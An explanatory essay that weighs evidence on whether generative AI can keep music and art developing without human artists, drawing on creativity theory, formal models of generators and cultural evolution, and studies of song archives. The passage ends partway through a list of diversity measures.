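# Can music and art keep developing without human artists? The evidence on generative AI as a source of novelty

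## What is disputed, and what counts as cultural development

Generative AI systems are programs that produce new music, images or text, usually after learning from a large collection of existing works, called training data. Anyone can now get a finished picture or song from one by typing a request. Apart from disputes over copyright and artists' incomes, this raises the question of whether music and art would keep changing if machines made most or all new works, or would stay close to what people had made before. Cultural development here means lasting change in what a culture makes and values, so adding a million tracks to a streaming service would not by itself count.

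In *Artificial creativity* (2016), an essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly, Mike Loukides asked whether a machine trained on all Western music from before Beethoven's birth in 1770 would produce anything as radical as Beethoven, and whether one trained on everything up to 1960 would arrive at Hendrix, the Beatles and Zappa. Loukides, a classical pianist, was thinking of oddities such as the first movement of the Fifth Symphony, which grows out of a four-note fragment, and the Opus 110 piano sonata, whose sections run together so that it is unclear how many movements it has. He expected that a machine that had studied Beethoven could imitate him, but thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that a machine would produce such music without having studied him.

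The test is harsher on the machine than it looks, because it excludes later music that Beethoven knew well. Nearly all the Mozart we now play, for example, dates from after 1770. A fairer test would include all music written before the work in question, and some tests on real systems do use a historical cut-off. It is also unclear what would count as passing. No other human composer would have written the Fifth note for note, so the machine would have to produce something "equally radical", and somebody would have to judge whether it had.

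### Three claims

The strong claim is that culture stops developing without human artists. An article in U.S. Catholic (August 2026) argues that today's AI just "slices and dices and repackages", and that the "cultural gene pool" will run down as systems repeatedly draw on their own output. The article limits this claim to present systems and allows that a more general AI might one day make new material.

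The popular version of the argument is simply that AI cannot be original. *Angine de Poitrine*, Ethan Zuckerman's June 2026 essay for the magazine Prospect, describes a masked rock duo from Saguenay, Quebec, whose strange, precise music spread online early that year. Many commenters on the video wrote that AI could never come up with this. The fashion designer Jeremy Scott told art graduates in Kansas City that AI cannot have an original idea, after revealing that AI had written the platitudes at the start of his speech. Zuckerman asked whether that is true, and if so, for how long. Developers can improve a system quickly when success is easy to check, as when a program either runs or doesn't. It is harder to check whether a speech is the right mix of funny and poignant, and for matters of taste developers depend on human ratings. That makes originality difficult to train for, but it doesn't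 justify the claim by Scott and the commenters that AI can never achieve it.

A weaker claim is that culture would keep developing, but more slowly or within a narrower range. In *'Visual elevator music'* (2026), Ahmed Elgammal, who directs the Art & AI Lab at Rutgers University, argued that endless variation is not innovation, because the millions of pictures a program produces may all come from a small part of what a culture could make. His own research led him to think that novelty requires a built-in incentive to depart from the norm. He called stagnation a real risk if generative systems keep operating as they do, but not inevitable. The essay then ends by declaring that stagnation is already happening, a much stronger claim than the argument before it. Cameron Shackell, of Queensland University of Technology, fears a "generic spiral" in human creativity and wants intellectual property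 law to privilege people over machines.

The counterclaim to both is that machines can supply unfamiliar material and that audiences, or other selectors, can select from it. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) develops this position most fully, arguing that intelligent machines now affect how cultural variants arise, how they spread and which of them survive. Its main example is the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five, and it estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its 37th move in the second game. AlphaGo had started by imitating human games and then played against itself, keeping unusual moves that turned out to win. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without any human games. The quality of human play, as scored by a later program, barely changed between 1950 and 2016 and then rose sharply.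 Players also began to find moves that differed from both the old human ones and AlphaGo's.

This is evidence that a machine can take a human practice in a new direction, but it supports the counterclaim less than it first seems to, for two reasons. First, the people who took up AlphaGo's moves were players, who correspond to artists and not to an audience. Second, Go has a winner, so a program can test a strange move by playing on, whereas a symphony has no win or loss to test a musical choice against. For generative art, Brinkmann and colleagues themselves say that researchers still debate whether machines can produce relevant work beyond the boundaries of human culture.

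One well-documented case of lasting artistic change with no human artist involved would refute the strong claim but not the weak one. The weak claim is about rates and ranges, so testing it requires a comparison with human artists.

### What an artist does

"Without human artists" is vaguer than it sounds, because artists do several jobs. They make variants, such as new tunes, images and sentences, and choose among them, discarding most. They also give works a meaning for some community and pass on techniques and styles. Brinkmann and colleagues separate variation, selection and transmission, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the same division. Meaning should be a fourth category, because many objections to machine art are only about meaning.

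Choosing among outputs is the human job most easily overlooked. In Goethe-Institut's *Listening out for the detail in AI-driven music*, the researcher and sound artist Oliver Bown points out that anyone can flick through 100 one-bar melodies and find a catchy one. A programmer can also build in enough musical constraints that most of the output is bound to be pleasant. Bown describes a talk in which the music educator James Humberstone had an audience pick notes at random, then looped and produced the result until it began to take shape as a melody. If random notes can be made to work this way, the quality of a song made partly with AI is weak evidence of what the AI contributed. Bown still sees no reason in principle why a system could not produce highly original music.

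As for meaning, Bown thinks listeners care about the backstory of music and use it to mark their place in society, so they may care less about music from an algorithm. Loukides doubted that anyone would be interested in Keats's "Bright Star" if a neural network had written it. Euronews' *'Our final, most soul-destroying humiliation'* (2026) quotes the songwriter Nick Cave on the power of song generators to "hollow out human endeavour". Zuckerman ends up asking whether AI should be making our art or running our calendars, according to UMass Amherst's summary of the essay. None of these objections depends on whether machine music is new. Meaning still affects development indirectly, because a community is unlikely to build on a song it doesn't care about.

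*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) directly tested whether people pass on what machines discover, though in problem-solving rather than art. It compared 15 human-only populations with 15 that each had three machines in the first generation. Each population ran for five generations of eight members. Strategies that the machines found, and that people seldom found on their own, persisted after the machines were gone, provided people could easily learn and teach them; people remain dependent on the machine for discoveries that nobody can learn.

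Taking the artist away therefore means different things in different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Makes variants | Chooses | Gives meaning | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A songwriter generates fifty melodies and keeps one | System | Songwriter | Songwriter and audience | Songwriter and audience |
| Generated tracks fill a streaming service and listeners decide which last | System | Listeners, steered by the service's rankings | Listeners | Listeners, rankings, later training |
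| AI output becomes the next AI input (a closed loop) | System | A program, or nothing | Nobody | System |

Only the closed loop removes people from every column. Loukides thought that humans would never be out of the loop in practice, but this did not reassure him. Beethoven could ignore listeners who heard his music as noise, whereas managers can retrain a machine until its output sells. Loukides quotes Frank Zappa's recollection that the cigar-chomping executives of the 1960s released odd records because they had no idea what would sell. Zappa thought they did more for experimental music than the hip young executives who followed. So audiences may well remain and still choose timidly. Experiments with listener-selected music examine the arrangement in the middle row.

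### New to whom, and in what way

The claim that AI "only rearranges" conflates the question of who something is new to with the question of how far it departs from what came before. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden separated the two. Her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) defines an idea as psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to whoever produced it, even if others had it earlier, and as historically creative, or H-creative, if it is also the first of its kind in history. For a generative system, the nearest equivalent of a P-creative idea is output unlike anything in its training data.

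Most tests can only measure whether something is new to the model. *CreativeBench* (2026), a benchmark for machine creativity, measures this rather than historical novelty because training data contains much of the human record but stops at some date. A system might reinvent a style that appeared after its cut-off, or one that nobody wrote down. Such a result would still be informative even though the style already existed, and Loukides's experiment tests for exactly this.

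Boden also distinguished three ways of producing new ideas:

- Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Macbeth's picture of sleep as someone knitting up a torn sleeve is an example.
- Exploration moves around inside an accepted style, whose rules are mostly unstated, to find out what it allows.
- Transformation changes or drops one of the rules, so that things become possible which were not possible before. Chemists thought of organic molecules as strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, and a whole branch of chemistry followed.

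When people say that machines can't do what Beethoven did to the sonata, they usually mean transformation. Boden warns that transformation has no sharp border with exploration. Any rule change, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change was fundamental. Most creative work is not transformation, and by her account even Mozart spent most of his time exploring. A machine that could only combine and explore might therefore keep a culture developing for quite a while, though perhaps not indefinitely.

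The masked duo from Quebec, for example, plays a double-necked guitar with twice the usual number of frets, which allows intervals smaller than those of standard Western tuning, over loops in shifting time signatures. Such intervals are common in Arabic and Turkish music, and there have been anonymous masked bands before. The act startled people, but it looks mostly like a combination of existing elements, which was new to one audience more than it was new in the history of music. Sceptical scholars accept that machines can also combine existing elements.

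Whether machines can go further depends partly on how they work. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, describe the procedure for language models, which treat text as a string of tokens (words, pieces of words or symbols). The model gives any string a probability by multiplying together the probability of each token given all those before it:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

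Training adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the texts in the training data become more probable. A shorter round of fine-tuning usually follows, which favours outputs that people rate highly or that have some other desired property. To generate text, the program draws one token from the predicted probabilities, appends it and repeats. It can also flatten the probabilities before drawing, which makes unlikely tokens more common. For example, if a melody model gives three possible next notes probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, taking square roots and rescaling changes these to about 70%, 22% and 7%, so the rarest note appears about seven times as often. Many image generators instead use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text description. Both methods can easily produce unfamiliar output, but it is harder to produce unfamiliar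 output that is good.

Franceschelli and Musolesi make the most careful case for the sceptics' premise, and they base it on this mechanism. They accept that AI agents, meaning language models that plan and use tools, already produce valuable and surprising results by interpolating between the examples they have seen or extrapolating beyond them. But they argue that agents do not yet produce work outside the dimensions that define a field, because they still sample from a probabilistic model of human language.

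The inference is weaker than it looks, because such a model gives some probability to nearly every string, including strings nobody has written. Departures are therefore rare but possible, unless the sampling method cuts off the unlikely tokens. The paper makes an exception for fine-tuning that pushes a model away from the human pattern it learned, and AlphaGo is an example of how far rewards can take a system that began by imitating people. Franceschelli and Musolesi also concede that nobody knows how to test for transformation in general. They classify GPT-5.2's derivation of a new formula in theoretical physics as looking beyond the examples, but someone else could draw the line elsewhere, since Boden says it is blurred. The paper's "not yet" is best read as a judgement about the systems of April 2026.

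Boden herself predicted the opposite. She thought AI could model all three kinds of creativity, and that combination would be the hardest because a program can generate endless combinations but needs vast cultural knowledge to select the apt ones. Models since trained on much of the web have all or much of that knowledge.

### Whether art improves at all

So far "development" has meant change, but many people want it to mean more. *Open-ended cumulative cultural evolution of Hollywood film crews* sorts theories of art history into fashion theories, in which styles come and go in waves, and progress theories, in which good practices accumulate and art in some sense gets better. It finds plenty of large-scale evidence for waves and very little for progress.

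The usual yardstick for progress is cumulative cultural evolution, the ratchet-like process by which people improve on what they inherited and hand on the improvement. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reduced it to four criteria:

1. Someone's behaviour, or a product of it, changes.
2. Others acquire the change by social learning.
3. The change improves performance, on some measure that stands in for genetic or cultural success.
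4. The cycle repeats, so that improvement follows improvement.

Homing pigeons meet all four criteria. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird of a pair with a naive one, and the routes ended up shorter than those of birds flying alone or in fixed pairs. Changing fashions in first names do not qualify, since a new name is no better than an old one. Mesoudi and Thornton include the aesthetic attractiveness of art among their examples of performance measures, along with the sharpness of cutting tools.

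*From Beethoven to Beyoncé* (Sinclair, Ursell and colleagues, 2022) disputes that example. The dominant view in philosophy is that a work has aesthetic value to the extent that it gives rewarding experiences to people equipped to appreciate it. A death metal track delights one listener and torments another, so any measure of value depends on whose experience it uses. Builders of boats for sheltered Arctic waters face a fixed problem and can compare their solutions, but the problem of pleasing an audience shifts as tastes change and audiences split. Musicologists mostly abandoned the idea of general progress in music during the twentieth century, and few would say that Radiohead's "Kid A" improves on the Beatles' "Abbey Road". The article on Hollywood argues that film crews did evolve cumulatively, becoming more complex. Sinclair and colleagues reply that this is progress in the means of production,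 and that a bigger orchestra does not automatically make better music.

The paper allows for local progress. Composers who share a technique can solve its puzzles one after another, as Boulez and Stockhausen did when they extended Schoenberg's method of ordering pitches to other aspects of sound. Some changes, such as linear perspective in painting, permanently alter what later artists can do. Surveys could also measure how far listeners agree, though the paper acknowledges that nobody has settled how much agreement the third criterion needs. Still, it leans towards the view that change in art is not strictly cumulative.

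If they are right, requiring machine art to improve on human art sets a standard that human art cannot meet either, at least not by any agreed measure. Generative systems have to be judged by a standard that Beethoven's successors could pass. The anthropologist Thomas Morgan and the biologist Marcus Feldman offer a different standard. According to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), they hold that animal cultures accumulate too, and that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended. Applying this standard to art would mean asking whether new kinds of work keep appearing, not whether they are better than the old ones.

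Humpback whales show that cultural change, diversity and improvement don't always go together. Sinclair and colleagues describe how all the males in a breeding population sing the same song at any one time, so there is almost no diversity within the population. Yet the song keeps changing, and occasionally the whole population replaces it with a completely different one, so a researcher who measured only diversity would wrongly call the culture stagnant. The song grows more complex between these revolutions and becomes simpler when one occurs, which is hard to reconcile with a ratchet of cumulative improvement.

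Change, diversity and improvement also need to be measured separately in generated music. Testing for change requires comparing works with a dated record of earlier ones, then waiting to see whether anybody builds on them. Measuring diversity requires comparing the works in a set with one another. Testing for improvement requires a stated goal and judges who accept it. If a system produced ten thousand different songs, all in styles heard on the radio in 1975, it would score very high on diversity but contribute nothing to change.

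## Formal models of creation by learning from past work

Formal models show that learning from past work does not, in general, limit a system to repeating it, contrary to the sceptics' basic argument. Building such a model requires a precise definition of learning, which makes it possible to work out whether repetition follows. A system that learned its training data perfectly would only repeat it, but real image generators learn imperfectly, in a way that yields new pictures. A population of pure imitators can also change its style for centuries if listeners choose which works the next generation imitates. In the models that do predict a limit, most or all of that limit comes from the assumptions.

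### Blending and splicing existing works

The economists Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, represent each work as a list of d numbers, which makes it a point in d-dimensional space. A corpus C is a set of such points. A generator g turns C into g(C), the set of everything that a system trained on C could produce. They require three properties:

- Preservation: g(C) contains every work in C, so the system can reproduce whatever it learned from.
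- Monotonicity: if a corpus D contains all of C, then g(D) contains all of g(C). Extra training data never takes an output away.
- Idempotence: g(g(C)) = g(C). Training the system on its own output adds nothing that it couldn't already make.

Very different generators satisfy this definition. The convex-hull generator blends existing works, producing every point on the line between two works or every weighted average of the works in a larger corpus. The splice generator takes each coordinate from some existing work, so it might combine one poet's vocabulary with another's metre. Liang and Lu illustrate both with poems that GPT-5.2 made from Shakespeare's Sonnet 18 and Emily Dickinson's "Because I could not stop for Death". According to GPT-5.2's own description, the blend softened Shakespeare's rhetoric and relaxed Dickinson's compression, while the splice put the sonnet's years and seasons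 into Dickinson's punctuation and stanzas.

Splicing can get further from its sources than blending. Works at (0, 0) and (1, 1) splice into (0, 1) and (1, 0), neither of which lies between the originals. The number of combinations also grows very fast. Ten works that differ from one another on each of twenty features can be spliced into 10²⁰ combinations. A system that only splices could therefore produce different works for longer than anyone could listen, although every feature would still come from an existing work.

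Liang and Lu are mainly interested in copyright, where the usual legal test is whether an output is substantially similar to a protected work. Imitating a style mostly doesn't infringe under that test. They instead propose a counterfactual test, under which an output depends on a work c if the system can generate it from C but not from C without c.

Suppose that works differ in only one respect, and that the corpus has works at 0, 1, 2 and 10. A convex-hull generator can produce everything from 0 to 10. Removing the work at 10 shrinks the range to 0–2, so everything above 2 depends on that one work. Removing the work at 0 eliminates everything below 1, while removing the work at 1 or 2 changes nothing. Only the outputs from 1 to 2, a tenth of the range, depend on no single work. If the corpus instead has a work at every whole number from 0 to 10, the outputs from 1 to 9, four-fifths of the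 range, depend on no single work.

The generator makes exactly the same things in both cases, so the fuller corpus makes its sources interchangeable without making it more inventive. Dependence is therefore a poor measure of how original a system is, whatever its legal merits. It is also easy to hide by adding generated works to the corpus. If the sparse corpus gains a generated work at 9, the independent range grows from 1–2 to 1–9, even though nobody could have generated the work at 9 without the one at 10. Liang and Lu prove that adding a dependent output to the corpus always enlarges the set of outputs that depend on no single work.

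Applying the test directly would mean retraining a system without the work and checking whether it can still produce the output, which is usually far too expensive. Researchers can approximate this by making a trained model "unlearn" the work or by comparing systems trained on different collections. Measuring resemblance is not an adequate substitute. According to *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026), earlier research on tracing outputs to training data supports the view that a work's influence doesn't correspond to its similarity to the output, and some similar works even have a negative influence. *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes a related criterion, under which a system must credit any input on which its output significantly depends.

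Liang and Lu's main theorem concerns the share of g(C), by volume, that depends on no single work, when works are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. If the distribution has light tails, meaning roughly that extreme works become exponentially rare and don't cluster in a few directions, this share converges to 1 as the corpus grows. (The theorem also requires a generator that can blend any two of its outputs, and whose range shrinks only slightly when the corpus does.) If the distribution has heavy tails, so that breakthroughs far beyond all earlier works keep occurring, the share can stay below 1 however large the corpus grows.

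Their heavy-tailed example is the Pareto distribution, a standard model for bestsellers and other superstar outcomes. When its exponent is 1, the second most extreme work is equally likely to lie at any fraction of the distance to the most extreme one, whether there are a thousand works or a billion. The gap between the two therefore makes up about half the range on average. With light tails, that share shrinks as works accumulate, but it can shrink slowly. Among a million works drawn from an exponential distribution, it still averages about 7%. Liang and Lu suggest that genre fiction may resemble the light-tailed case and avant-garde art the heavy-tailed one, but they don't measure either.

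The stagnation in these models follows from how they are defined. A convex-hull generator with works from 0 to 10 can never produce 11, because its definition limits it to that range. Retraining it on its own output doesn't extend the range, a property called idempotence. This property is an assumption that no experiment on a real system supports, so these models are not evidence that machines stagnate.

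Liang and Lu defend the assumption as fairly harmless. If one round of generation adds something new, they say, we can repeat the process indefinitely and treat the end result as the generator. This settles down if returns diminish, but otherwise it can end somewhere very different. For example, a system that can go one step beyond anything in its corpus makes 11 from 10, then 12 from 11, and running it forever produces the whole line. That end result has all three properties and excludes nothing. So the narrow range comes from the hull, since idempotence by itself doesn't imply one.

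Liang and Lu say that the definition could apply equally to human creative processes. In their theorem, though, new works arrive as random draws independent of earlier works, and the generator only fills in the space around them. If the draws represent works by human artists, the model assumes that people invent and machines recombine. Using it to support the strong claim would require showing separately that people can produce works outside the hull and that machines can't.

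### Why an image generator doesn't just copy

For diffusion-based image generators, one version of the sceptics' argument is a theorem. During training, a program adds noise to the training images and a network learns to remove it. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain what would happen if a network learned this task perfectly. Given a noisy picture, it would calculate the probability that each training image was the source, then shift the picture towards the training images in proportion to those probabilities. As the picture got closer to one image, that image's probability would rise and the picture would shift more strongly towards it, until it became an exact copy.

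A model that learned perfectly would therefore just memorize its training data. Any originality in these systems has to come from failing to meet their training objective, and the puzzle is why that failure produces sensible pictures instead of garbage.

Kamb and Ganguli explain how convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture, can produce new images. These networks are local, meaning that the change they make to a pixel depends only on the pixels around it. They also treat nearly all positions alike, so a patch from the top left of a training image can appear anywhere. A local network can't identify which whole image a noisy picture came from. The best it can do at each pixel is to compare the surrounding patch with all the patches in the training data and move towards the closest ones. Distant parts of the picture then come to match patches from different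 images, and Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic.

Their smallest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A perfect learner could produce only those two. A local learner that uses 3 × 3 squares can produce black-and-white pictures in which every pixel has the majority colour of the square around it, with the picture's opposite edges treated as joined. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this rule. A picture 32 pixels wide can have almost five million arrangements of such stripes, not counting blobs or other shapes.

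Even this tiny system can do more than repeat its training data, since it produces pictures that nobody put into it. The claim that it can only rearrange that data is much better supported, because under the theory every finished pixel has exactly the colour at the centre of some training patch, and no grey ever appears. This is a very productive kind of combination in Boden's sense.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their equations and to trained networks, then compared the finished pictures pair by pair. The networks had learned from four standard collections of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, animals and vehicles, and celebrity faces. The median r², which is 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.89 and 0.96 depending on the network and the collection. The test involved some fitting, because Kamb and Ganguli had to set the patch size at each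 stage to match the trained network.

The theory also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture turns into a leg regardless of how many legs are forming elsewhere.

Many image generators add attention layers, which violate the theory's main assumption by linking distant parts of a picture. On one such network, the theory's median r² dropped to 0.77, still above the 0.48 for a theory of pure memorization. In the largest group of cases, the network's picture looked like the predicted mosaic with a recognizable object carved out of it. Attention's contribution to novelty is still unexplained.

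Researchers also dispute where the locality comes from. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found similar locality in an optimal linear denoiser, a much simpler program without convolutional filters. They traced it to the way neighbouring pixels in the training images vary together, and on this view a network's locality comes mainly from the images it is trained on.

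Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, think that neither explanation is enough. They trained variants of a common network on the same 1,000 celebrity faces and started all of them from the same noise. The standard design produced fairly realistic new faces. It has three pooling layers, which shrink the picture so that each later calculation covers more of it. Adding a fourth made the network mostly produce copies, and using only two badly distorted the faces. Since the variants shared the same data, the data can't fully explain these differences. Patch size can't either, because a variant with fewer internal channels had the same patch size as the standard design but produced blurred faces.

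Their result suggests that machine learning produces useful novelty only within a narrow range of settings, between copying past work and generating incoherent images. Designers presumably found that range partly by looking at the pictures, so people had probably already done some selecting before the system made anything for the public.

Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, extended the patch theory to models that treat an image as a grid of symbols. On photographs with eight possible values per position, the theory's most likely value matched a trained network's about 92% of the time with 3 × 3 patches, but only 82% with 7 × 7 patches. They expect this drop because the training set covers a smaller fraction of the possible patches as patches get larger. They leave attention-based models to future work. None of these four papers tested music.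 In music, a patch would presumably be a short stretch of sound, and the equivalent of a third leg might be a second final cadence.

### How imitators can change a style

All these models learn from a fixed set of training data, whereas in a human culture each generation learns from the works that the previous generation made and its audience kept. *Statistical Evolutionary Laws in Music Styles* (Nakamura and Kaneko, 2019) reports a trend in 9,727 pieces of Western classical music by 76 composers and proposes a model of this process to explain it.

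The trend concerns tritones, intervals of six semitones such as C to F sharp, which traditional theory classes as dissonant. For each piece, Nakamura and Kaneko calculated what share of the intervals between successive notes were tritones, leaving out repeated notes and octave leaps. From 1500 to 1900 the average share rose steadily. The standard deviation, which measures how much pieces differ, rose with it, so the ratio of the two stayed roughly constant at slightly under 1. Non-diatonic motions, pairs of successive steps that don't fit into any one major scale, showed the same tendencies less clearly. Because the files lacked composition dates, the researchers dated each piece by its composer's year of birth, but other dating methods gave similar curves.

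The model has creators and evaluators. Creators in generation t produce pieces whose tritone share θ follows a distribution φₜ(θ). They use a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that fits the data approximately. Evaluators then give each piece the weight

w(θ) = φₜ(θ)^τ · exp(−ν · φₜ(θ))

where τ is the strength of their taste for the typical and ν the strength of their taste for the novel. A positive τ favours pieces that resemble many others, and a positive ν penalizes pieces in a crowded part of the range. The next generation of creators learns a new beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the weighted pieces. Creators do nothing except imitate what the evaluators favoured. They have no liking for dissonance, or for novelty.

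If evaluators reward only typicality, the standard deviation shrinks towards zero and the style stops changing. If they reward novelty while tritones are still rare, the average frequency of tritones rises, because a rare feature can increase much more than it can decrease.

Suppose tritones make up 5% of a piece's intervals on average, and the most common share is 2.6% (a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 38). With ν = 0.1 and τ = 0, a piece with 15% tritones gets about four times the weight of a piece with 2.6%. Pieces with hardly any tritones also gain weight because they are unusual, but they can be at most 2.6 percentage points below the most common share, while a dissonant piece can be ten or more above it. One round of selection therefore raises the average from 5% to a little over 6%. The next generation learns 6% as normal, so a piece has to be more dissonant than before to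 stand out, and the average keeps rising even though every composer is an imitator.

Liang and Lu's convex hull would stop this drift at the most dissonant piece in the corpus. Nakamura and Kaneko's creators can pass that point because they learn a smooth curve, and a curve learned from a limited number of pieces assigns some probability to shares higher than any of those pieces had. Language models and other probabilistic generators can go beyond their examples in the same way. But at least in this model, such a process can't introduce a feature that nobody has yet used, since tritones are there from the start. The model explains how a rare feature becomes common, but it doesn't explain how somebody came up with the symphony or the electric guitar.

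The historical data fit this story but don't establish it. Nakamura and Kaneko compared their model with a rival in which evaluators have a fixed preference for more of the feature. When tuned to each of the two features separately, the rival fits both slightly better. They prefer their own model because one pair of settings roughly fits both features, though even in that comparison the rival had the smaller error on non-diatonic motions. They also don't rule out other causes, such as random copying, publicity and an active role for creators. Defenders of human artists believe in the last of these. Perhaps composers wanted more dissonance, and audiences came to accept it.

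The beta curve was also an assumption in 2019. *Conjugate Distribution Laws in Cultural Evolution via Statistical Learning* (Nakamura, 2021) later showed that curves of this type arise from statistical learning if people learn from members of the older generation other than their parents.

In a second collection, of 761 songs in the Japanese popular genre enka, unusual rhythms instead became rarer over time and the songs became more alike. The model can reproduce this if typicality counts for more than novelty, and it predicts that the average will eventually level off. Listeners' preference for typical enka songs can be enough to narrow the genre. Human songwriters wrote all of this music, so having human creators doesn't guarantee that a style will become more varied.

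In the model, an evaluator is the formula for w, so neither role has to belong to a person. Nakamura and Kaneko suggested that the approach could lead to automatic composers that go beyond imitating fixed training data. One can't tell from the equations whether real listeners reward novelty in machine-made music.

### When easier copying slows a culture down

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) reach a gloomier result in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, largely because they model people who still do the learning, but with AI. They warn of a "cultural collapse", by analogy with model collapse, the deterioration of AI systems trained on AI output.

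Their starting point is a model that Joseph Henrich published in 2004, with Tasmania as its case, of how a population can accumulate or lose skills. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person around. The typical copy falls short by an amount α, but results vary with a spread β, and occasionally a learner does better than the master. The next generation then copies that learner. With N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

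Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

leaving out a constant factor that affects all cases equally. Copying errors pull the culture down, while variety and sheer numbers push it up.

Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both α and β. They distinguish using it as a complement, where people take suggestions but still write the essay, from using it as a substitute, where AI writes most of the essay. The complement cuts errors by 20% and spread by 5%, and the substitute cuts both by half. With their baseline values of α = 1, β = 0.5 and N = 1,000, the formula gives these results:

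| Population | α | β | Change in skill per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 0.5 | 2.74 |
| AI as complement | 0.8 | 0.475 | 2.76 |
| AI as substitute | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.37 |

Halving the errors raises progress by 0.5 per generation, but halving the spread lowers it by nearly 1.9. At these baseline values, AI slows progress whenever the percentage cut in spread is more than about 27% of the percentage cut in errors. In a population of a million, the threshold falls to about 14%, because a large population gets more of its progress from rare exceptional learners.

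In the full simulation, people also copy how others use AI, in proportion to how skilled those others seem. Populations that begin with some substitute users do better at first, but those that begin with complement users overtake them after 18 generations.

Individuals have little reason to wait that long. With the baseline values, the average learner ends up 0.71 below the master without AI, but only 0.36 below with AI as a substitute. When everyone can copy everyone, substitution takes over. Each person gains by adopting it, even though the population advances more slowly.

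Separating people into groups can reverse the outcome. Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 people into three groups, one with no AI, one with a few complement users and one with a few substitute users. When people mostly copied AI habits within their own group, the complement group had time to pull ahead, and the other groups then adopted its habits. This happened in one run with 85% of interactions inside the group, but in a broader comparison it happened only when that share was above about 90%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that organizations should keep some boundaries between them and that developers should build more varied models from more varied data. Creative tools and tips spread easily online, so it seems hard to keep 90% of musicians' interactions within their own groups.

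The slowdown depends on AI reducing β a lot relative to α, and Zhong and colleagues chose those values. They cite studies that found less variety in writing done with AI, but acknowledge that their model lacks strong quantitative validation and that researchers have seldom tested Henrich's original model directly. Skill in the model is also a single number, which suits violin technique better than musical style, where Sinclair and colleagues argued there may be no agreed scale.

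The AI in the model never discovers anything, either; it only changes how well people copy one another. The model therefore leaves out learning from a non-human master, as Go players did when they took up AlphaGo's moves. Zhong and colleagues note that they also left out the possibilities that people working with AI might get through generations faster and that developers might respond to sameness by making their systems more varied.

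### Assumptions behind each result

| Result | What it assumes | What changes without it |
|---|---|---|
| A generator gains nothing from its own output (Liang and Lu) | Idempotence | A system that can go one step past its data may in time reach anything |
| In a large corpus, almost no output depends on a single work (Liang and Lu) | Independent works from a distribution with light tails | One extreme work can account for a large part of the range, however big the corpus |
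| Networks make new pictures by matching patches (Kamb and Ganguli) | Each calculation uses only a small part of the picture | A perfect learner copies; networks with attention fit the theory less well |
| Imitators' music becomes steadily more dissonant (Nakamura and Kaneko) | Evaluators reward novelty, and the feature already exists but is rare | With typicality alone, the style freezes |
| Heavy use of AI slows cumulative change (Zhong and colleagues) | AI reduces variety a lot relative to errors, and makes no discoveries | Skill grows as fast as before, or faster |

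## What archives of songs and scores show about human innovation

To tell whether culture would develop more slowly without human artists, we need to know how fast it develops with them. Archives of recordings and scores suggest that this pace is modest. Most human music stays close to earlier music, and being unusual has not reliably made composers influential. Researchers disagree about whether popular music has become less varied, mainly because they measure variety in different ways.

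### Fifty years of American hits

*The Evolution of Popular Music* (Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues, 2015) analysed 30-second clips of 17,094 songs that appeared on the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly American singles chart, between 1960 and 2010. Software estimated the chords in each clip and sorted its timbre, or sound colour, moment by moment into 35 classes. A method for finding topics in text then grouped chord changes that tend to occur in the same songs into eight harmonic topics, and grouped the timbres into eight timbral topics in the same way. One harmonic topic captures the dominant-seventh chords typical of jazz and blues, and its average share fell by about 75% between 1960 and 2009. Another, which captures music without identifiable chords, hardly appeared before the late 1980s and peaked in 1993, with the rise of rap.

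Mauch and colleagues looked for periods of rapid change by comparing the music of every three-month period with that of every other. They found three "revolutions", around 1964, 1983 and 1991, when the music of the preceding years differed sharply from that of the following years. At the peak of each revolution, the charts changed four to six times as fast as in the lull that followed. The largest was in 1991, when rap expanded at the expense of rock.

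The first revolution coincided with the arrival of the Beatles, so it offers a test of how much particular artists matter. Mauch and colleagues reduced the topics to four main dimensions and found that the charts were already moving along all four before "I Want to Hold Your Hand" came out in America in December 1963. The Beatles and the Rolling Stones were ahead of the other hits on two of these dimensions and sounded like everyone else on the other two. The researchers concluded that the British bands exploited a revolution already under way, and sped it up to the degree that others imitated them. This counts against the importance of those two bands more than against that of artists in general, since human musicians also made the American music that was already changing.

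The study also tested an old complaint, that a few large companies have made pop ever more uniform. It used four yearly measures of diversity:

- the number of different songs in the charts
- the effective number of styles, out of 13 that a clustering program had found
- the effective number of topics
- the spread of songs around the average

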